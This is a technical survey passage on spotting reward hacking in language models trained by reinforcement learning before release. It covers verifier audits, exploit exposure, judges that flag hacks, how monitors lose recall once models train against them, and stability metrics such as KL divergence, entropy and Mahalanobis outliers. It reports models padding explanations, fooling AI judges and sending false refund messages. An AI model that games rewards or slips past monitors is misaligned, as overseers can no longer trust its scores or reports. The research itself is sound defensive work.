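A verifier that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. A second verifier, which checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, had a selection error of 0.208. It was optimistic because adding irrelevant features to a sufficient list never makes the list insufficient.

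The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier and tracked the true score throughout. The model started with a true score of 0.731. Training on the exact reward raised this to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Under the sufficiency verifier, the proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. In a typical explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features when only three determined the decision.

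The verifier that checked only the decision did harm in a different way, because it soon gave nearly every answer the full reward. The model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps and ended with a true score of 0.714. A gate would record a perfect reward and a slightly worse model, even though the model had not learned to hack the reward.

Large scoring errors did not always harm training. One verifier used an outdated policy with a rule missing, and its scores were 0.31 to 0.38 below the true ones. The models trained on it still reached 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as those trained on the exact reward, because the verifier mostly ranked explanations correctly. A gate that only measured the gap between the verifier's scores and the true ones would have wrongly flagged these models.

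The audit also corrected the team's expectation that the model would hack an AI judge. They had expected this because the judge's average score at the start of training was 0.884, while the true score was 0.731. The audit measured a selection error of only 0.090 for the judge and a slightly negative gap, which pointed to little harm. The trained model reached 0.865.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. In all ten new runs, training with the sufficiency verifier led to a lower final true score than training on the exact reward, and the effect was statistically clear in seven. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, far below the 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the smaller loss. A team can therefore use the audit as a warning about a verifier, but not to predict how much damage the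 verifier will do. The audit also requires examples whose true quality is known, which are harder to get for a chatbot than for an access policy.

### Which flaw the model will exploit

A verifier can have many flaws that a model never finds. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore audited the verifier and the model together. The verifiers were AI judges that compared answers to maths problems with a reference answer. Some judges accepted a bare claim that the answer was correct, or a single bracket.

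For each of 14 known flaws, the team measured how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers sampled at each training step to get the flaw's "exposure", their term for the expected number of times per step that it earns a reward. A flaw that appears in 3% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 4.6. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7, so the model will probably learn the first one sooner.

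Models learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw with the highest exposure was the first they learned to exploit in all 12, while the flaw the judge accepted most often was first in only 6. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and another with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one of three.

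To get these results, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws in the models beforehand. In the original model, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of them, and models without planted flaws did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. The method covers only flaws on the list and predicts only the first exploit, which another exploit later replaced in some runs.

A gate could apply the same calculation to a finished candidate. If wrongly rewarded answers are more common in the candidate's output than in the incumbent's, the team has a specific reason to distrust the candidate's higher score.

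### Exploits too rare to count

Some exploits are so rare early in training that ordinary tests miss them. If a team checks 1,000 outputs and finds no hacks, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a training run that samples 25,000 outputs per step could reward about 75 hacks each time.

The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such small rates with importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. They gave a model the opening of a line of reasoning that led towards an exploit, let it finish, and counted how often it cheated. They then weighted each instance of cheating by how likely the model was to write that opening itself, relative to the source of the opening. If the model cheats in 20% of attempts but would write such openings only a millionth as often as the source does,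 the estimated rate is 0.2 in a million.

The openings came from a copy of the same model, which the team had trained on exploits without any reasoning. When allowed to reason, this copy tended to reason towards cheating in words the original model might plausibly use.

Over the first 15 training steps, the method's estimates were between two and five orders of magnitude too low. At the first checkpoint, it estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. Most of the early exploits came from harmless reasoning that happened to produce cheating code, and the chosen openings did not capture these cases. Of the 56 exploits found at step 15, 62.5% had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. By step 44, this share had fallen to 16.7%.

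The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. The team used the rise over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of attempts. By the second cut-off, at around step 14, the estimates for all 6 types that later passed 10% had risen more steeply than those for any of the 10 types that did not.

EleutherAI cautions that this was an easy test. The team fine-tuned one model directly on examples of cheating and compared it mainly with models trained on other material, so the method mostly had to tell these models apart. A real reinforcement-learning run may produce exploits that nobody has thought to look for. For now, a rising estimate could justify testing a candidate more closely, but a low estimate is not evidence that the candidate is safe to promote.

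### The share of outputs that a judge flags

A team can also ask an AI judge whether an output is a reward hack. The judge reads the task, the answer and often a record of everything the system did, and the gate uses the share of outputs the judge flags. This can catch hacks that no score would reveal, such as copying a published solution.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests AI agents on machine-learning tasks that contain optional shortcuts. Two judges see each agent's file accesses, calls to the scoring program and final code. They also see its scores on a public test and a held-out test, so they can check whether an improvement on the public test carries over to the held-out one. The average share of runs flagged ranged from 20.8% for a Kimi model to 76.1% for a Claude model. Counting only the runs in which the agent engaged with the task raised the Kimi model's share to 46.8%.

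Developers now also use such judges during training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports on two large models trained mainly for coding and other agent work. Before training, the team removed leaked solutions from the test environments and had an agent search for remaining ways to cheat. They fixed what it found and repeated the search until it could find no more. During training, a grading agent compared attempts at the same coding task, and any attempt it confirmed as a hack received a reward of zero.

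The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training, but each training step included 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, so 2% would be about 500 attempts per step. The grading agent confirmed a hack when it had evidence that the attempt relied on an external or leaked answer, so other ways of passing a weak test may not have counted.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a verifier-strength judge that first lists what a coding task requires, without seeing the hidden tests. It then checks whether the tests would catch a violation of each requirement and tries to write incomplete solutions that pass. An ambiguity judge looks for tests that reject reasonable solutions. The company discarded tasks that failed these checks. During training, another judge examined solutions that had passed the tests, and those confirmed as hacks received no reward.

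A weak test can cause a gate to make a false promotion, and an overly strict one can cause a false block.

### When the flags have shaped the training

Setting the reward for flagged hacks to zero makes sense during training, but it makes the flagged share weaker evidence afterwards of how often the model hacks. The model still earns reward for hacks that the judge misses, so training can make them more common.

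Let h be the true share of hacks, r the share of hacks that the judge catches, and f the share of honest outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = r·h + f·(1 − h)

Suppose a judge flags 2% of outputs and has no false positives. The true share of outputs that are hacks is then 2.5% if the judge catches 80% of hacks, and 10% if it catches 20%. A gate can't distinguish these cases without the judge's recall (the fraction of hacks it catches), which can change when the system is trained against the judge.

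Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are hacks at first and the judge catches 80% of them, so it flags 8% of outputs and misses another 2%. Suppose that after training with these flags, the judge flags 0.5% of outputs and misses hacks in another 6%. The flagged share has fallen by a factor of 16, but the true share has fallen only from 10% to 6.5%. A gate that requires a flagged share below 1% would pass this model.

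Using a new judge at the gate helps less than one might expect. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained models against one judge in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. That judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges never used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

A more reliable check is to have people review a random sample of high-scoring outputs that the judge did not flag, from both test tasks and replayed customer conversations. If reviewers find no hacks in 300 of these outputs, hacks probably make up less than 1% of all unflagged high-scoring outputs, provided the reviewers can recognise them. As with Keeta's test cases, the team must keep these reviews out of training.

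## Stability metrics: divergence, entropy, variance and score drift

Unlike held-out tests, second judges and human reviewers, stability metrics don't try to judge the quality of outputs, so they need no correct answers or human ratings. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward. None of the formulas below includes the true reward, so an unusual value is a reason to investigate a candidate but can't show whether the candidate is better or worse than the incumbent.

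### KL divergence from a reference model

KL divergence compares the candidate with a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, let π(y|x) be the probability that the candidate writes the response y, and let π₀(y|x) be the same probability for the reference model. Then

KL = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. In practice, a team samples responses from the candidate, calculates the logarithm for each one, and averages over many prompts. Two identical models have a KL divergence of zero.

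The logarithm for a whole response is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, the word fragments the model writes. Longer responses therefore tend to have a larger divergence, and a limit is hard to interpret unless it is stated as per token or per response. A limit of 0.05 nats per token allows 15 nats over a 300-token response, which is more than best-of-n sampling produces with n = 60,000.

Verma uses the 0.05 figure to check that a faster inference engine still produces the model's normal outputs. One engine that stored intermediate results in an 8-bit format reached 7.61 nats per token without further training of the model. A gate that compares two models should run both on the same engine.

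Training settings also affect KL divergence. Wang and colleagues give the usual training objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a low divergence may mainly reflect a large β. But a large β doesn't guarantee a low divergence. Verma warns that many implementations of GRPO, a common training method, add the KL penalty in a way that produces the wrong gradient, so it restrains the model less than β suggests. A gate should measure the finished candidate's divergence instead of relying on β.

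### Why a small divergence can hide a serious hack

Suppose that only one thing about a model changes: it used to show some behaviour in a share q of its responses, and now shows it in a share p. The KL divergence per response is

KL = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If other things change too, the divergence can only be larger.

For example, a support assistant might falsely tell customers it has issued a refund in 1 of every 100,000 responses before training and 35 after. The first term of the KL divergence is 0.00035 × log 35, or 0.00124, and the second is −0.00034, so the total is about 0.0009 nats. At a million responses a day, false refund messages would rise from 10 to 350 a day.

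| Change in the candidate | Smallest possible KL per response (nats) |
|---|---|
| False refund messages rise from 1 to 35 in 100,000 | 0.0009 |
| False refund messages rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.014 |
| Correct answers rise from 20% to 80% | 0.83 |
| Replies that open with a greeting rise from 10% to 100% | 2.3 |

A divergence ceiling low enough to catch the false refunds would also block the models that had learned to answer correctly and to say hello. Kwa and colleagues showed that hacking can coexist with low divergence when reward errors are extreme, but a rare harmful behaviour can do so without such errors.

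Sampling makes the small shift even harder to see. If a team samples 1,000 responses from the candidate, there is a 70% chance that none contains a false refund message. In that case, the estimated divergence would be −0.0003, even though the true divergence cannot be negative.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a change concentrated in a few of them. Verma scored 2,048 tokens of maths text under a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Half of the total change in log-probability fell on the 5% of tokens where the original model had been least certain of the next token.

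### Precision, and divergence inside the network

When a gate sets its limit close to zero, rounding errors can decide the outcome. Verma found that calculating a KL divergence with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers changed the result enough to flip a gate's decision. The calculation sums many small differences between large log-probabilities. 32-bit numbers near 400, a plausible size for the log-probability of a whole response, are about 0.00003 apart, and the resulting rounding errors can build up over thousands of terms. A team should specify the number format along with the threshold.

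Some teams also measure change inside the model with attention-space KL, which compares attention weights before and after training. The model's attention heads assign these weights to each earlier token when processing the next one. Output KL, used in the formulas above, compares the probabilities of what the model writes. A change elsewhere in the network can greatly alter the outputs while barely changing the attention weights.

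Verma trained 14-billion-parameter models on maths problems and tested them on AIME, a competition-maths benchmark, letting them reason at length before answering.

| Training method | Attention-space KL per head | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Small add-on weights only (LoRA) | 0.000104 | +0.9 |
| All weights, with 8-bit storage | 0.000219 | −10.8 |
| All weights, in 16-bit format | 0.000222 | −23.6 |

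The model that lost 23.6 points had only 2.1 times the attention-space KL of the model that lost nothing, and almost the same KL as a model that lost less than half as much. Verma attributes the loss to collateral damage from narrow training, not reward hacking, and the result does not show whether output KL would have raised an alarm. The scores also depended heavily on how the team ran the benchmark. When the 16-bit model always chose the most likely next token and did not reason at length, it appeared to have gained 16.7 points.

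### Output entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If p(v) is the probability of token v, then

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

and a team averages H over all positions in its sampled responses. A model that hesitates equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats at that position. If it favours one of them by 99 to 1, its entropy is 0.056 nats.

Entropy falls whether a model settles on the right answer or on a trick that always earns the reward. Low entropy accompanied very different outcomes in two of Verma's runs. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter model collapsed while learning to fix software bugs. Its entropy dropped from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, its attempts became identical, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens.

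The second run trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths. Verma stopped it around step 50 because its entropy had fallen below a preset floor, then resumed it. The held-out score rose from 0.586 at step 50 to 0.653 at step 70 before levelling off. Runs in this series had an entropy of 0.05 to 0.08, so a floor of 0.04 would have separated the two cases. But nobody could have known that in advance, and the right floor depends on the model, the task and the sampling settings.

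Steady entropy doesn't prove progress either. After Verma fixed the collapse in the bug-fixing run, one version had stable entropy but declining reward. Another ran stably for 146 steps but stopped improving because the task was too hard for a model of that size.

These examples explain why Verma's gate doesn't block a candidate on low entropy alone. They concern collapse and learning, so a team can't use them to estimate how often hacking lowers entropy.

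### Reward variance within a group

GRPO and similar methods sample a group of attempts at each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. For G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G and an average of r̄, the variance is

Var = (1/G) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the variance of rewards across attempts at a prompt equals the pass rate times the fail rate, so it can't exceed 0.25. When all attempts earn the same reward, the variance is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

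Zero variance becomes common as a model gets better. With eight attempts and a 50% pass rate, all eight get the same score less than 1% of the time. This rises to 43% at a 90% pass rate and 85% at a 98% pass rate. A model that has learned to fool the checker on 90% of its attempts produces the same figures as one that solves 90% of the problems. A model that fails 90% of its attempts also has the same variance.

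The average reward can distinguish a model that nearly always fails from one that nearly always passes, but telling skill from hacking requires a measure outside the reward. With the access-control verifier that checked only the decision, low variance correctly showed that the model had stopped learning from the reward. It did not show that the reward was wrong.

### Response length

Length, the average number of tokens per response, is the simplest of these metrics. A team can divide it by the incumbent's average on the same prompts. An increase may be padding, but the model may also have started to show its working, or users may be asking harder questions.

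Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that part of the growth in length is padding. They trained some models with an ordinary reward model and others with one designed to ignore features unrelated to human preferences. The second group wrote much shorter replies, and GPT-4 generally preferred them.

Response length is weak evidence of reward hacking on its own, and it did worse than disagreement between reward models in the comparison by Akter and colleagues. A gate can use length better by comparing responses of similar length to check whether the candidate still gets a higher reward.

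### Variation across training seeds

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data and the attempts the model samples. A random seed fixes these choices, so repeating a run with k different seeds shows how much the outcome depends on luck. If the runs have final scores x₁ to x_k and an average of x̄, their standard deviation is

s = √[Σ (xⱼ − x̄)² / (k − 1)]

A wide spread across runs may mean that some runs found an exploit and others didn't, as happened with one of the judges Lyu and colleagues tested. But a narrow spread doesn't rule out an exploit, since every run may learn the same one.

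Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the measured value. Because the metric describes a training recipe, a gate that receives a single checkpoint can't calculate it unless the team trains more copies.

A gate can measure the noise in its own test with little compute by sampling new answers from the same checkpoint. Verma first found that a 32-billion-parameter model trained in 16-bit format beat a 4-bit version by 6.7 points on AIME. After four evaluations of each, the 4-bit version was ahead, averaging 0.525 against 0.500, and the difference was not statistically significant. A gate that relied on the first evaluation would have favored the 16-bit model because of noise.

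### Population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures how the distribution of a score has shifted. To apply it to reward scores, a team divides the scale into bins and records the share of the incumbent's scores in each bin, eᵢ, and the share of the candidate's, aᵢ. Then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · log(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The population stability index (PSI) is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the candidate's and the incumbent's binned score distributions. Suppose there are two bins, split at the incumbent's median, so that each holds half of the incumbent's scores. If 60% of the candidate's scores fall in the upper bin and 40% in the lower one, the PSI is 0.1 × log 1.2 − 0.1 × log 0.8, or about 0.04. A common rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as minor and values above 0.25 as major.

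The PSI would also be 0.04 if 60% of the candidate's scores fell in the lower bin, so the index doesn't distinguish a rise in scores from a fall. A shift to 80% in the upper bin gives 0.42, a "major" change, whether the candidate has improved or has learned to exploit the reward model. Even if the false refund messages had a bin to themselves, their rise from 1 to 35 in 100,000 would give a PSI of only 0.0012.

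New prompts or an updated reward model can also shift the scores, so the team needs to score both models on the same prompts with the same frozen reward model. The team must also merge empty bins, because an empty bin makes the formula infinite.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports an early test of whether divergence can detect reward hacking. The researchers trained agents in four simulated environments with nine flawed rewards, and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour.

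In one simulation, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that the many cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the passengers in the stopped car were stuck. A team that tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this, and any threshold based on those networks' behaviour might not have suited the larger ones.

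Pan and colleagues then gave a detector a trusted agent, which people had checked and found acceptable. An unknown agent acted in the simulation, and at regular intervals the detector compared the action probabilities of the two agents in the same situation. One version averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is

JSD = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)

where P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average. Another used the Hellinger distance, ½·Σ(√P − √Q)², and took its range over the run instead of its average.

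The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Agents tested | Average Jensen–Shannon | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, acceleration penalty too small | 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
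| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, lane-change penalty too small | 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic policy, political cost left out | 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The range of the Hellinger distance did far better than the average Jensen–Shannon divergence on the pandemic task, but worse on three of the other four. The tests used few agents. One of the researchers labelled them and left out the ambiguous ones, so real decisions would probably be harder.

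These were small control networks, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. A later paper, *Correlated Proxies* (2024), returned to a pandemic task and used divergence as a penalty during training. It compared penalties on the agent's actions with penalties on its occupancy measure, which records how often the agent reaches each state of the simulation. With a KL penalty, the best average result was −10.24 for occupancy and −12.20 for actions, where closer to zero is better. Small differences in actions can add up to very different situations, which a comparison of single actions may miss. But the occupancy penalty did better only when it was strong, and weak occupancy penalties gave worse results than weak action penalties.

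For a software agent, the equivalent would be to compare the end states that the candidate and the incumbent produce, such as which files they changed or how many refunds they issued.

### Outliers inside the reward model

Research on language models has since looked for signs of hacking in the reward model's internal representation of each response. InfoRM, the reward model that Miao and colleagues designed to ignore irrelevant features, compresses a response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers. Its training penalises any information in the vector that doesn't help to predict which response people prefer. The outlier test then has four steps:

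1. InfoRM converts a set of responses from the starting model into vectors, and the team calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each response from the newly trained model, with vector s, the team calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). A shift counts for more in directions where the original responses varied little.
3. If the original vectors follow a normal distribution with d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The test flags a response if a distance that large would have a probability below 1%. With 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 and the cut-off is about 168.
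4. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

An unchanged model should have a MOP of about 1%. The baseline may be somewhat higher in practice, because Miao and colleagues discard the most extreme original responses so that the normal distribution fits better.

They tested the method on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, refused a harmless request or went off topic. In plots of the results, hacked responses consistently lay far from the starting model's usual region, while normal responses from the trained models stayed close to it. The MOP was low early in training and rose sharply as outliers appeared. The plots support the general link between hacking and outliers, but they don't provide a false-positive rate for designing a gate.

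In an ordinary reward model's internal space, the responses were more scattered, and outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. A team that wants to use the test therefore has to train InfoRM too, even if only for monitoring. Even in InfoRM's space, Euclidean and cosine distances failed to separate hacked from normal responses.

Miao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with an ordinary reward model and used the MOP to decide when to stop. On two datasets, GPT-4 rated the resulting model well above one trained without early stopping, and also above one trained with a KL penalty. This is the best evidence here that a stability metric can improve a decision about when to stop training. However, it comes from one fairly old model, and a gate must instead compare a finished candidate with an incumbent.

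The labels also limit what the test has shown. GPT-4's three criteria were repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant text, which are all visible departures from normal writing. They did not cover confident false statements or flattering answers, which InfoRM might not distinguish from normal responses. Conversely, a useful new skill could produce responses unlike any from the starting model. Miao and colleagues also offer a training method that penalises the Mahalanobis distance directly. After such training, a low MOP shows that the penalty worked, but it is no longer independent evidence that the model isn't hacking.

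*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal from the language model itself. This "energy loss" is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the model's final layer minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it, averaged over the tokens of a response. It grew throughout reinforcement learning, and it grew more in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. Penalising the change improved results. On one set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the penalised Llama 3 8B model in 68% of comparisons and the unpenalised one in 12%. Because energy loss also rises in normal responses, a gate would need to learn from healthy runs how much of a rise to expect.

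## Turning the metrics into a decision to promote or block

A gate may have to base a single decision on a dozen readings for one candidate, such as a higher reward, a flat held-out score, low entropy and a small drop on one slice. Some gates require the candidate to meet every criterion. Others combine the scores, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

### Requiring every criterion

Verma's gate requires all of them. The team writes down the thresholds for each family of tasks before training starts.

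| Criterion | To pass | If the candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | Beats the starting model by more than run-to-run variation would explain | Do not promote |
| Test size | At least 500 cases, more for small differences | Test again |
| Comparison | The same script scores both models | Block |
| Entropy | Above a floor for the task family | Run an extra test, and block only if other signs agree |
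| Reward variance | Above zero, with few groups whose attempts all score the same | Block |
| KL divergence | Below a ceiling taken from stable runs | Block if the score rose while the model drifted this far |
| Format | At most about 5% malformed outputs | Block |

The margin for the held-out score depends on how much results vary between training seeds. To show that one training method beats another by Δ, a team needs about

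n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

runs of each method. Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and the two z values set the confidence level and the power (the chance of detecting a real gain). In Verma's runs, σ was about 5 points. At 95% confidence and 80% power, a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs of each method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. This is a sensible standard for a claim about a training method. But a team that releases one finished checkpoint doesn't need to know whether the same recipe would work again, so the uncertainty in the test itself matters more.

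The next two rows deal with that test. One of Verma's checkpoints answered 66.7% of trivia questions correctly on a set of about 36, but only 55.6% on a set of 500. In another case, the evaluation script cut a model off after 512 tokens, before it had finished reasoning, and the model looked broken. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and stricter answer extraction, it scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% for its starting model on the same script. A team that compared the cut-off result with a published score for the starting model would have blocked a sound candidate.

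Low entropy blocks a candidate only if its reward variance has also collapsed and its held-out score has not changed. But a candidate in that state already fails two other criteria, so the entropy criterion never changes the result by itself. In practice, it triggers an extra test for regressions and unfamiliar inputs.

The reward-variance row can wrongly block a strong candidate, because zero variance is also common in models that solve most of their problems. The team therefore has to measure variance on problems the model still finds hard. The KL row comes closest to a test for hacking because it blocks a candidate whose score rose while its outputs moved far from the reference model, but it has the weaknesses of any divergence ceiling. For the format row, the team must build prompts exactly as it did in training. Agents that use tools face a stricter format limit.

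These are one practitioner's rules, drawn from small training runs. Each row responds to specific runs that went wrong, and the chapter that presents the gate does not report how often the gate's decisions are right.

### Letting a gain offset a loss

Keeta's gate, described earlier, averages simulation accuracy, A, with the share of conversations free of confirmed errors, which is 100 minus the bad-case rate, B:

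S = ½[A + (100 − B)]

A candidate proceeds to the live comparison and human approval only if its score, S, at least matches that of the in-house version currently in use. Jiang and colleagues combined two measures into a single score so that a small loss on one would not block a larger gain on the other.

| Version | Accuracy, A (%) | Bad-case rate, B (%) | S | User satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (points) |
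|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 |

A rule that blocked any update that did worse than the previous version on either measure would have rejected three of these five updates. The bad-case rate rose in V2, and accuracy fell in V4 and V5. V4's accuracy fell by less than one case out of 559, so blocking it would have made little sense. V5 passed about 6 fewer cases than V4 but had about 12 fewer bad ones, which looks like a good trade.

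The same formula would accept worse trades. It weights a point of accuracy the same as a point of bad-case rate, so the most a candidate can lose on one score depends on how much the other can improve. V5's bad-case rate is 1.97%, so a candidate with no bad cases could lose at most 1.97 points of accuracy and still be accepted. But a candidate that passed every simulated case could be accepted with a bad-case rate of 7.87%, four times V5's.

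For example, GPT-5.4, the commercial model that Keeta wanted to replace, has an accuracy of 96.80% and a bad-case rate of 4.60%, which gives an S of 96.10. A candidate with those scores would qualify to replace V5 even though it would more than double the rate of confirmed errors. A candidate that had learned to exploit the simulator's checks could pass in the same way.

The rule also doesn't account for chance variation in the scores. If each score came from an independent sample of 559 cases, the gain of 0.54 points from V4 to V5 would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. Jiang and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these measures.

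A higher S also does not guarantee more satisfied users. S rose by 1.1 points from V0 to V1, but the satisfaction gap to GPT-5.4 widened from 4.57 to 8.02 points. Few users left ratings in that period, so the widening may be noise. The team does not assume that simulated results carry over to real satisfaction, so the live comparison follows.

Jiang and colleagues define a stricter standard for the larger goal of replacing GPT-5.4. In every operating context (each combination of policies, tools and prompts), the in-house model's quality must be within a set tolerance of GPT-5.4's, and it must commit at most as many serious violations as GPT-5.4. It must also cost less. This standard would prevent a gain in one context from hiding a loss in another, but the gate for individual updates does not apply it. In V5's live period, satisfaction was 1.73 points above GPT-5.4's overall but 3.29 points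 below it for refunds and compensation, although each topic had few ratings.

### What an average hides

The smaller a slice is, the larger the drop an average can hide. If a gate allows the average to fall by t points, a slice with a share w of the cases can fall by t/w points without failing the gate. With a tolerance of one point, a slice with 2% of the cases can fall from a 95% pass rate to 45%. If gains on other cases raise the average by one point, they cancel this drop and the average does not change.

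A failure confined to a small slice of traffic takes far fewer cases to find by testing that slice than by enlarging the whole test. If the pass rate on a slice that makes up 2% of traffic falls from 95% to 45%, the overall pass rate falls by only one point. Reliably detecting a one-point fall from an overall rate of 80% takes about 25,000 cases per model, whereas about 20 cases per model from the slice itself would usually reveal the failure. A 500-case test drawn in proportion to traffic would contain only about 10 cases from the slice, so the team has to add more.

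Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, derived a similar bound for a simulated humanoid robot. That gate decided when to make the training harder, not when to release a model. It compared the robot's tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, with a limit of 0.25 radians. If one of J joints misses its target by e for a fraction ρ of the movement, and no other error exceeds ε, the average is at most

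ρe/J + ε

If a miss lasted about 30% of the movement, the gate would accept an error of several radians, more than the joint could make. In the actual run, the robot was supposed to lift one leg, but its hip missed the target by 59°, or about 1.03 radians. Yet the logged average was 0.06 to 0.07, and the gate raised the difficulty at every check. A rule against falling did not help, because a robot can avoid falling by keeping both feet on the ground.

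Bora's remedy was to use the largest error of any moving joint and to test the outcome directly, by requiring the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for part of the movement. For a language model, the equivalent would be checking the worst slice and the end result, such as whether a refund went through. The code must also measure what the gate claims to measure. One of Bora's scripts found the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, so it gave a clean result even though the robot fell 38% of the time in another direction.

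Larger tests do not correct a biased measurement. Training adds random noise to the robot's movements so it tries new things, and the training log recorded foot height with this noise on. The reading was 61% to 69% of the target, but without the noise the robot did not lift its foot at all.

In another test, all the simulated robots started together and were pushed at the same point in their stride. A sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of them, but one of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. When Bora randomised the timing, stronger pushes caused more falls, as expected. These results come from one simulated robot, but a gate for language models could have similar flaws. It might sample answers with the training settings instead of the settings users get, or test only the first turn of each conversation.

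### Combining hard limits with judgement

Many gates set hard limits on some metrics and leave room for judgement on others. Zeloni and colleagues let a team assign each metric one of three modes. A failure in "observe" mode only appears in the report, a failure in "review" mode sends the candidate to a person, and a failure in "block" mode stops it. Some failures stop the candidate regardless of these settings or any gain in quality, including leaked personal data or secrets, a mismatched document version, and malformed output.

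Spotify uses a related rule for product experiments, described in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024). The company ships a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and the data show that no guardrail metric has worsened by more than an agreed margin.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains that, under this rule, each extra success metric gives a useless change another chance to look good. With eight independent metrics, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of success metrics. Guardrails do not count towards that number, because every added condition makes shipping less likely. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the team tests each success metric at 2.5%, rather than the 0.4% it would use if it counted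 all twelve.

Part of this argument fails for reward hacking. Schultzberg reasons that shipping is correct if a success metric has really improved, even if a guardrail passed by mistake. But a hacked candidate does improve a success metric that is a proxy, and the guardrail it harmed may be the only thing that can block it. The guardrails still need no correction, because a guardrail with unacceptable harm passes by mistake at most 5% of the time. A candidate has to win on only one success metric, so each should be a held-out measure.

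Adding guardrails increases false blocks. If a sound candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 80% requires about a 98% chance of passing each guardrail, which takes more test cases.

A check for a specific hack can catch what a performance score misses. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that rewrites an agent's prompts, tools and code after each batch of 40 training questions. An update passes the performance gate if accuracy does not fall on the current batch and falls by no more than 0.025, or one question, on each of the two previous batches. The paper says accuracy on the current batch must improve, but it sets the required margin at zero, so a tie also passes.

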